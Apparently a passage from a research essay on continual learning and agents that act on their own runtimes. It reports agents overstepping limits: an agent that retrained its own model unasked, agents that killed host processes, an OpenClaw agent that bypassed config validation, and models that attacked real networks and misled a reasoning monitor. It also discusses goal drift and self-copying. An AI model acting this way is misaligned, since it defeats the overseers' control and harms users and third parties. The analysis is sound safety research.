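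An agent has also changed its own underlying model without being told to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application the agent maintained. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem. It fine-tuned the shared model and installed the new version, which then also powered future instances of the agent. The researchers had given it access to the weights, the training tools and the ability to deploy a new model, but had not mentioned training.

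### The big world hypothesis

One argument for agents that never stop learning comes from the big world hypothesis, set out in a 2024 paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. The Canadian research institute Amii (2023) summarized an earlier talk by Javed. According to the hypothesis, the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act. It should instead use its limited capacity for what matters now and keep changing what it knows.

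Suppose a shop has 1,000 suppliers, each with its own billing rules, and its bookkeeping agent can remember 100 sets of rules. Each month, a different 50 suppliers send invoices. An agent that learns 100 sets of rules and then stops will know the rules for about 10 percent of the invoices. An agent that keeps replacing old rules can handle each supplier correctly after its first invoice of the month. An agent with room for all 1,000 sets could learn them once and stop, provided the rules don't change, so skeptics can hope that bigger models will remove the need for constant learning.

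*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) calls for test environments where finite capacity always limits the agent and an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Researchers can meet the first condition by capping an agent's memory or computing power, but a cap is somewhat arbitrary and prevents them from studying what a larger agent could do.

### An agent inside the Game of Life

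*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cap by putting the agent inside its environment. It defines a "universal-local environment" as one that can run any algorithm and in which every small part follows the same rule and changes only in response to nearby parts.

Lewandowski and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, to prove that such environments exist. A cell's next color depends on its present color and those of its eight neighbors, so its color $k$ steps ahead depends on a block of $(2k+1)^2$ cells, which is 25 cells for two steps and 40,401 for a hundred. Researchers have shown that patterns in the grid can work as a general-purpose computer, so a large enough pattern could run an agent, though Lewandowski and colleagues do not suggest building one there.

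In their model, an agent is a finite patch of the environment with input cells, output cells and an interior that holds its memory. The environment's own rule runs the agent. If influences can reach the interior only through the input cells, the agent is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with memory and a partial view of its world. A Cartesian boundary can therefore accurately describe a patch of a physical world.

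But this boundary does not protect the agent. In the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If one crashed into the agent and scrambled its memory, the glider would count as an input in the model and the damage as an update. Lewandowski and colleagues do not study such collisions, so their results do not resolve the anvil problem.

The proof that capacity is always limited works by counting states. An interior of ten two-colored cells has 1,024 possible states. If its input doesn't change, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't count to 2,000. Twenty cells raise the limit to about a million, but however many cells there are, some counts are too long.

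The same is true of any finite machine, including one outside its environment. Embedding also guarantees that the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the environment may need several steps to carry out one of the agent's steps. Soares's bounded predictor had a similar problem, because it always ran more slowly than its hypotheses about the world.

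MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) connects limited capacity to naturalized induction. An agent that modeled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. Extra capacity can solve the supplier problem because the list of suppliers does not grow with the agent. However, it cannot give the agent a complete self-model, because a larger agent has more to model. An approximate self-model may still be good enough.

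### An objective that requires continued learning

Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective that uses up whatever capacity an agent has. They call it interactivity, and it is high when an agent's future behavior is complicated but predictable from its past. "Behavior" here includes observations as well as actions. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence, interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

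$$I_T=K(\text{next } T \text{ steps})-K(\text{next } T \text{ steps}\mid \text{past})$$

Some invented figures show how it works:

| Behavior | Bits needed without the past | Bits needed with the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one action | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Acting on coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Repeating a long, intricate routine | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The main theorem relates the highest interactivity an agent can reach to its capacity $C$:

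$$\alpha C-O(1)\;\le\;\max I_T\;\le\;C+O(1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction less than 1, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the agent. More capacity therefore raises the limit on interactivity but never removes it. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates the behavior itself. But the definition also counts observations, so an environment that played the same long random recording twice would give even a tiny agent a high score the second time.

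No program can calculate $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own behavior. One copy stays frozen over the next few steps while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the difference between their squared errors:

$$\hat I=\sum_k\bigl[\delta_k^2(\text{frozen})-\delta_k^2(\text{learning})\bigr]$$

If the frozen copy's squared errors are 5, 6 and 7 and the learning copy's are 5, 3 and 1, the score is 9. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, its actions may become regular enough for the frozen copy to predict well, which also lowers the score.

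The experiment has no outside world, so the agent sees only its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next list. At every step it simulates ten steps ahead, adjusts its policy to raise its score, acts, and trains its predictor on the result.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network, both with up to four layers. A deep linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A deep nonlinear network also turns negative numbers into zeros between layers, which lets it represent many more functions.

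The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing wave-like actions whose pattern kept changing. A fixed predictor could track the wave briefly, but only one that kept learning could track it for long. Widening the linear network raised its score slightly, while adding layers raised it a lot and made its behavior oscillate more.

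According to Lewandowski and colleagues, adding layers to a linear network lets it change its function faster. The extra layers don't let it represent more complicated functions, because a single linear layer can represent any function the whole stack can. The experiment therefore shows that faster adaptation improves performance on this objective. It does not show that a bigger agent understands itself better.

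The nonlinear network's collapse is also hard to interpret. Lewandowski and colleagues link it to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn as its data keep changing. But they acknowledge that their training method may be partly responsible, because simulating ten steps through four layers is like training a network 40 layers deep, which can be unstable.

### Whether useful work has the same property

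The experiment supports one part of the forecast, because the agent generated changing data for itself without outside input. But the large penalty for ceasing to learn comes from how the objective was defined. The score is the errors of a frozen copy of the learner minus the learner's own errors, so an agent that doesn't learn must score zero. Many useful tasks don't require continued learning. For example, a program that sorts a list correctly today will still do so in ten years.

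Cursor's results do not show which kind of task coding is. Its updated models did better than earlier ones, but that would also happen if training were approaching a single best model and could stop there. Cursor could find out by keeping an old version in use. Suppose the updated model is 2 points better after a month. If the gap is still 2 points after a year, training produced a lasting improvement. If the gap has grown to 20 points and the old version's results have declined, the work has probably changed.

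Programming would change even without Composer, so the forecast needs a comparison between projects. If Composer causes some of the change, the old version should fall behind faster on projects that use the updated model than on similar projects that don't.

Evidence on whether more capacity prevents forgetting is limited. Luo and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, found that further training damaged models' existing knowledge and reasoning, and that the damage increased with size between 1 and 7 billion weights. These models were much smaller than those behind today's leading agents. Zheng and colleagues later found that some knowledge that seemed forgotten could be recovered, because the model still had it but no longer applied it to the task. Freezing the network's lower layers largely prevented this apparent forgetting.

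Training on new tasks can also weaken a model's safety training. According to Hou and colleagues, tests with the TRACE benchmark showed this in models trained on a series of tasks, which also became worse at following instructions.

### How continual learning might change an agent's goals

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on LessWrong, examines how such changes could affect an agent's goals. It defines a continual learner as any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. An effective continual learner also updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently and retains its existing abilities.

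The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three routes to changed goals:

- Developers may lose control over what a model learns from. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior. After release, the agent's job provides the training. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time.
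- The agent may reorganize its values. Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. Conflicts between goals could prompt it, as could situations that the agent's instructions don't cover. A continual learner may keep such a conclusion after the session ends.
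- Goals may spread between instances of a model through shared memories or weight updates. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an instance a reason to shape later ones.

The routes could combine if one agent picked up a bad goal at work, generalized it through reflection and passed it on. The case for all this rests mostly on argument and analogy. According to the post, several other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals.

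Continual learning would also make pre-release evaluations less informative. Auditors can currently run a fixed model through thousands of test scenarios. But once an agent has worked for months, its memories contain long chains of connected events that testers would struggle to imitate. Auditors could test the agent at regular intervals, but this would be expensive and might be too slow to keep up with weight updates. Cursor's schedule allows more than 30 new versions during a week-long audit.

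The post's main safeguards are updates that people can read and a limit on how far updates can move the agent in total from the version that testers examined. In the customer-service example, an operator could block any version whose rate of closing complaints unsolved was more than 5 percentage points above the original model's. This would stop the drift at the twentieth update, after about four days, even though no single update looked alarming. But the operator would have to know in advance which behavior to measure.

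Another proposal is to repeat character training, which teaches a model its intended values and conduct. A developer that updates an agent's weights every day could add a little of this training before each release. The post expresses cautious optimism that better character training will be hard to override.

Readable updates also have a drawback, because an agent that stores everything it has learned in text files could copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. The post still describes hidden memories shared between many instances as more worrying. It predicts that companies will be reluctant to release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, although competition from open-source developers could push them to do so.

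Continual learning could also improve safety. Readable memories would give monitors something else to inspect, and developers could retrain an agent soon after it misbehaved. An agent that remembered its earlier work could also explain its actions better. That would improve one part of its self-model, but the agent would not learn from those memories how training had changed its weights.

### Where changed goals and wrong self-models meet

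These worries about goals are separate from naturalized induction, because an agent could predict exactly how training would change it and still end up with different goals, or keep the same goals for years without knowing which server it runs on.

Both problems arise when an agent has to predict how its actions will affect its later policy. The customer-service agent might want to keep solving complaints, but to protect that goal it would need to know that training reinforces closing them early. An ideal agent whose prior gives the true hypothesis nonzero probability (a "grain of truth") would eventually predict such effects, but there is no comparable guarantee for a language model in training.

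Better self-knowledge could make the goal problem worse. One reader objected that the post did not discuss wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. A respondent for the post agreed that wireheading deserved a mention but considered it less central, noting that a model can sometimes hijack its reward during ordinary training and that a continual learner need not have access to its reward mechanism. The respondent added that continual learning still makes it more likely that an agent will be given such access or learn enough about the mechanism to take control of it. AIXI also takes control of its reward signal under Bensinger's preference solipsism, but it needs no self-model to do so.

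Irregular's coding agent changed the weights of its own future instances while trying to repair an application. It may have understood that it was doing so, or it may have treated the model it shared with the application as another faulty component. To find out, testers could check whether the agent retrains the application's model just as often when the agent itself runs on a different one, and whether it stops when the original task includes the sentence "this model also runs you".

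## Evidence from agents that operate on the machines that run them

An agent can damage itself without access to its weights. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop routinely starts and stops programs, and its own runtime is one of them. If a command to stop programs matches too many, it can stop the runtime as well, which is a form of the anvil problem. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) explains that such agents run with all the privileges of the user who launches them. Every part of the runtime has the same privileges, including the part that checks permissions, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any one part.

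Most of the public evidence comes from bug reports and blog posts, and agents appear to have written several of them. Agents' explanations of their own behavior call for some caution because an agent can invent a cause, as the one that misread its own summary did.

### Commands that kill too many programs

Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line coding agent. Issue 3033 in its public bug tracker, from 2026, describes an accident on a Windows computer. The agent needed to stop a running application to rebuild it. Instead of looking up that one process, it killed every process named "node" or "dotnet" that had started in the past three hours. Many programs run on the Node.js and .NET platforms, including Copilot CLI, so the agent's own host process was among the targets.

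The agent's next two tool calls failed with only a message that a tool was "interrupted". It assumed the tool was unreliable and realized what had happened only after the user asked whether it was still there. It had done the same thing earlier in the session, with the same result. It is unclear exactly which processes died, but some part of the runtime must have survived or restarted, because the conversation continued.

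Copilot CLI's standing instructions prohibit commands that kill processes by name and require the agent to give a specific process number. The agent used a command that selected processes by name and then killed each one by number, which followed part of the instructions' wording but defeated their purpose.

The vague message still carried some information. Suppose the agent had given a 1 percent chance that its command had hit its own runtime, in which case both of the next calls would fail. Suppose also that ordinary faults interrupt 2 percent of calls, independently of each other. After two interruptions in a row, the chance that it had hit its own runtime would be

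$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.02^2}\approx 0.96$$

Ordinary faults often happen several in a row, so the real figure would be lower. The possibility would still have been worth checking, and an agent that never considers it learns nothing from the message.

The three-question test points mainly to carelessness. The command would have killed anyone's Node.js programs, and agents do kill programs that belong to their users. In *Auto-allow can kill processes*, Dan reports that an agent in the Cursor editor killed a server Dan had set up to keep running, in order to use the same network port. In *Agent YOLO mode gone wild*, another Cursor user says an agent shut down Visual Studio, the user's programming software, because it seemed to be in the way.

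The test's other two questions have no clear answer for Copilot CLI. Nobody told the agent which process it ran on or asked it beforehand. Its instructions included a rule about killing processes but didn't describe its own setup. The aftermath was specific to an agent acting on itself, however, because the agent had damaged the machinery that would have shown it the result.

The bug report proposes several repairs. The runtime could refuse any kill command that doesn't identify one specific process by its number. It could also trace the chain of processes that launched the agent's command line and refuse to kill any of them. Failing that, it could tell the agent that its session had died and that the last command was the likely cause. People who trust learning expect a capable agent to trace its parent processes itself.

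A user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment for agents, posted a one-line report of the same accident. The agent killed processes named "node", which crashed the whole environment and, in effect, the agent itself. The post has too little detail for the test, but it shows that the name collision is not limited to one company's product, since Claude Opus 4.6 ended its own session in Claude Code through a similar one.

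OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with an internal model built to work unattended for long periods. The model had many stuck file searches and every command it issued hung, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its pod, the group of isolated programs in which it was working. The command timed out and never ran, perhaps because of the same fault that had prompted it. OpenAI found the attempt while replaying earlier tasks to test new safeguards, which missed it. OpenAI rated the miss low severity.

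Schmalbach, in *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, points out that the command's reach depended on the model's permissions, not on which processes were stuck. Linux would have spared only the process issuing the command and the system's first process. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model's runtime was on the same pod. If it was elsewhere, as in Anthropic's split design, the model would have kept running and seen the result. Because the command targets everything, it can't show whether the model was mistaken about which process was its own, so this too looks like carelessness.

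The same account has evidence for both sides of the dispute. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept trying, so it had more chances to do damage. But OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember kept them better behaved for longer.

A public bug report also contains a real case similar to Soares's Heating Up game, in which an agent's own computation affects the outcome. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe an agent that noticed a process using 401 percent of a processor core, or about four full cores, and then made the overload worse by starting more servers in the background.

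### Edits that restart the agent

OpenClaw connects language models to messaging services through a central program called the gateway. The gateway is part of the agent's runtime, and the agent can edit its settings. Issue 44705 in OpenClaw's bug tracker, which SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026) summarizes, describes what happened in March 2026 when a user asked an agent to set up a new model provider:

1. The agent wrote the new settings to the configuration file.
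2. The change triggered a restart of the gateway, which killed the agent.
3. The user's message remained in the queue.
4. The agent ran again, read the message and wrote the settings again.

The cycle then repeated. The suggested workarounds were to delete the configuration file by hand after each restart or to have the user make such changes directly.

Each part of this system has a sensible purpose. A restart loads the new settings, and the queue keeps unfinished messages so that a crash doesn't lose them. Automatic restarts kept this mistake going, although they protect an agent from many of its other mistakes.

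This loop comes closer to an embeddedness failure than the killed processes do. If the agent had made the same edit to a gateway on another machine, the restart would not have interrupted it, so it would have finished the task and the message would have left the queue. But the loop does not show that the agent held a false belief. Each new run may have known that the edit would cause a restart, but not that an earlier run had already made it. A one-sentence note that the edit had already been made would probably have ended the loop, as would checking the current settings before writing, but nobody reports having tried either.

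OpenClaw's developers have since removed the trigger. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, the gateway now applies changes to model providers without restarting. An agent that updates the OpenClaw software itself still causes a restart, but it can leave a message for the session that follows. Other safeguards in OpenClaw's configuration guide limit the damage from a bad edit:

| Safeguard | What the gateway does | What can still go wrong |
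|---|---|---|
| Strict validation | Refuses to start if a setting is unknown or malformed | A valid setting may still be a bad choice |
| Refusal of destructive writes | Blocks changes that drop certain essential entries or shrink the file by more than half, unless the writer explicitly allows them | A small change may do as much harm |
| Last working configuration | Saves a copy after each successful start | The gateway stays down after a failed start until someone runs the repair command |
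| Limits on changes and restarts | Accepts three changes a minute from one device and waits 30 seconds between restarts | A loop could still restart the gateway up to 120 times an hour |

Validation protects the gateway only if the agent doesn't bypass it. In *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, an agent describes trying to send a WhatsApp message from a Telegram session, which OpenClaw's settings did not allow. It found an example of the necessary setting in the documentation and tried to apply it, but OpenClaw twice rejected the change as invalid. The agent then bypassed the check by using a short program to write the setting into the settings file. It restarted the gateway, which failed to start properly.

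The user ran the repair command, and the gateway ran for about three seconds before crashing again. According to the agent, its running session still held the faulty configuration, and the software had written it back to the file. The user had to stop the gateway completely, delete eleven lines by hand and start it again. When the agent finally looked up the list of valid settings, it found that the example had the setting in the wrong part of the file. The corrected version worked immediately.

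This agent evidently knew that the gateway was its own, since it restarted the gateway on purpose. It also ignored a correct warning. The post describes a habit of working around safety checks, and mentions that two days earlier the agent had broken all the agents on the machine by editing OpenClaw's program files. Such an agent would probably have treated someone else's server the same way. The fact that the gateway was the agent's own mattered only during recovery, when the user was trying to repair a file that the agent's session was helping to corrupt.

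OpenClaw's developers also had to rebuild the rules about which settings an agent may change. At first they kept a list of forbidden settings. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), a security notice from April, reports that the list had omitted several important ones, including those that control the agent's sandbox. Version 2026.4.20 added them, but within days the developers abandoned the approach. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the hand-maintained list no longer kept up with the software. Since version 2026.4.23, an agent using the gateway's configuration tool can change only a short list of permitted settings, which mostly concern prompts, models and when the assistant responds to a mention.

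Suppose a program has 500 settings, of which 100 are dangerous, and its developers have put all 100 on a list of settings that an agent may not change. A new release adds 50 settings, including 10 dangerous ones, and nobody updates the list. The agent can now change all 10. If the developers had instead listed 20 settings that the agent may change, it could not change any of the new settings, including the 40 harmless ones, until someone added them to the list.

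The advisories are about attackers who take control of a model with planted text, so this is a security hole under the test. The permitted list also stops honest mistakes, but only when the agent makes changes through the gateway's tool. An agent that can write directly to the configuration file, as the one in *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)* did, can still make a dangerous change that passes validation. To prevent that, the operator also has to stop the agent from writing to the file.

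### Self-destruction without a mistaken agent

An agent's runtime can also shut itself down without any action by the model. In July 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, which fixed a fault in the background service that runs several agents at once on Linux. An abnormal shutdown could leave a corrupted record of the service's workers, after which the service killed itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.199 Major Updates* (2026) says this significantly affected people who ran multiple agents in parallel.

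To an outside observer, this case is hard to distinguish from the Copilot CLI accident, because in both, something the agent's own system did ended its session. But no model chose to kill anything in this case, so the test's questions about what the agent knew don't apply, and a better self-model would not have helped. The same release also fixed a fault in which an automatic restart silently undid a user's command to stop a background agent. If a model had undone the command, many people would have called it resistance to shutdown.

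Sometimes it is hard to separate an agent's choice from a software fault. *how i took myself offline* (2026) is a postmortem by Moto, an agent that manages infrastructure for the company West AI Labs. At 2:01 one morning, Moto restarted its own OpenClaw gateway, although its rules reserved that decision for a person. Half an hour later, a scheduled job installed a large update but lacked permission to restart the gateway. The old version therefore kept running for almost eight hours while its connections failed.

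When the new version eventually started, it treated the old process as a stale duplicate and killed it. The operating system's service manager restarts any process that dies, so it started another copy. The copies then killed each other about every 28 seconds for half an hour, until a person noticed that Moto was gone.

Moto says its own restart set off the chain of failures and concludes that an agent inside a system "cannot reason safely about restarting that system." The timeline doesn't support much of this. The update, the missing permission and the conflict between the two programs would apparently have produced the loop even if Moto had done nothing at 2:01. Moto failed to follow a rule it knew about, but the long outage looks like an ordinary software bug. The company is building a product that requires human approval for this type of action, so it has a reason to prefer Moto's interpretation.

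One of the repairs is more relevant to the forecast because it fixed a failure of self-administration by increasing the agent's infrastructure access. To let the scheduled job restart the gateway, the company gave OpenClaw's account on the machine permission to control system services without a password.

### Models that discounted signs of a real network

An agent can also be wrong about what its host is connected to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models treated much of what they found as part of the exercise.

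In July, Anthropic described the cases it then knew of as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now identifies two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even when that could cause harm. The balance between belief and recklessness differed in each of the three cases it studied in depth.

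Claude Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real when it saw that evidence in isolation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident without the surrounding history, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1 percent as real in its written reasoning.

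Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, the same share as before, which suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation. Adding an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

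An internal research model's behavior depended more on whether it believed its environment was real. It tested its surroundings at length and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the environment was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated.

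But the task had evidently influenced the model's belief. Separate copies judged 66 percent of the evidence to be real, while the model itself had judged 31 percent to be. In another set of replays, Anthropic gave the model an approved way to abandon the task if its environment had failed. The model always took it within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company. But it wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

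In some cases, therefore, the models really were mistaken about where their actions took effect, but recklessness helped to cause the mistake and sometimes made it irrelevant. The mistaken belief is part of an agent's self-model in a loose sense, since a host's network connection is a fact about the host. But the damage was to other people's systems, so the test's comparison between the agent's own property and someone else's cannot be made.

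Hints rarely stopped Claude Mythos 5, while plain statements usually did if they came at the right moment. A reminder of which systems were within the task stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. An accurate description in an agent's prompt may therefore become less effective during a long task, which makes it less likely that one true sentence will fix most errors of this kind.

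In a simulated re-creation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the models' claims that their environment was simulated were correct this time.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended, so ordinary engineering would also have prevented them. One of the safeguards it proposed, a monitor that read the models' reasoning, missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A safeguard that relies on the agent's own description of its situation can inherit the agent's mistakes. Blocking the network connection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on that description.

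### Counts without a rate

These cases establish that agents stop their own runtimes and break their own configurations. They don't establish how often. The number of public reports is a product:

$$\text{reports}=N\times e\times q$$

Here $N$ is the number of sessions, $e$ is the share in which the failure occurs and $q$ is the share of failures that someone reports. Suppose there are 134 reports from 100 million sessions. If people report one failure in ten, the failure occurs in about 0.001 percent of sessions. If they report one in a thousand, it occurs in about 0.13 percent, a hundred times as many. Accidents in which agents kill their own sessions may be especially underreported, because a user who sees only a crash has no reason to suspect the agent's last command.

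Al Hasan and Biswas come closest to a broad count. They searched 16,586 reports about 13 coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 24 involved damage to the host system or the software release process. They rated 326 of the 547 high or critical in severity. The counts include only failures that people reported, and the categories don't separate failures affecting an agent's own runtime from those affecting a user's other programs.

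*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also found more ordinary faults than agentic ones. It examined 771 failures reported on GitHub that occurred as agents carried out actions, and classified 61 percent as non-agentic and 39 percent as agentic. Of the reports it checked for repairs, only 17 showed any, and in 13 of those, people had changed something other than the agent itself. The sample is small, but the result matches the OpenClaw and Claude Code cases, where developers repaired the runtime.

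The final search in Anthropic's investigation covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no cases of similar severity beyond the original four. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate, because many of the transcripts came from settings with no internet access, where a model could not have broken into an outside system. A useful rate would count only the sessions in which the failure was possible. For self-inflicted shutdowns, those are sessions in which an agent had permission to stop its own runtime and some reason to stop a program.

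Only one of these sources follows a single system over time. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu documented 22 silent failures in eight weeks, meaning failures that raised no usable alarm. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70 percent of them, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

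In four of the incidents, a model turned corrupted input into a confident false account. In one, a logging bug put an error page into the assistant's stored data, and the model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The other 18 incidents had causes such as unexpected operating system behavior, swallowed error messages and missed installation steps. The longest-lasting failures occurred at the interfaces between components, as in Moto's conflict between two programs that each managed the same process.

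Wu reports that silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, in new forms, even as the operators added defenses. This is some evidence that engineering will not steadily eliminate such faults. But the data cover eight weeks of one changing system, its operators classified the failures themselves, and most of those failures did not depend on the model's beliefs about itself.
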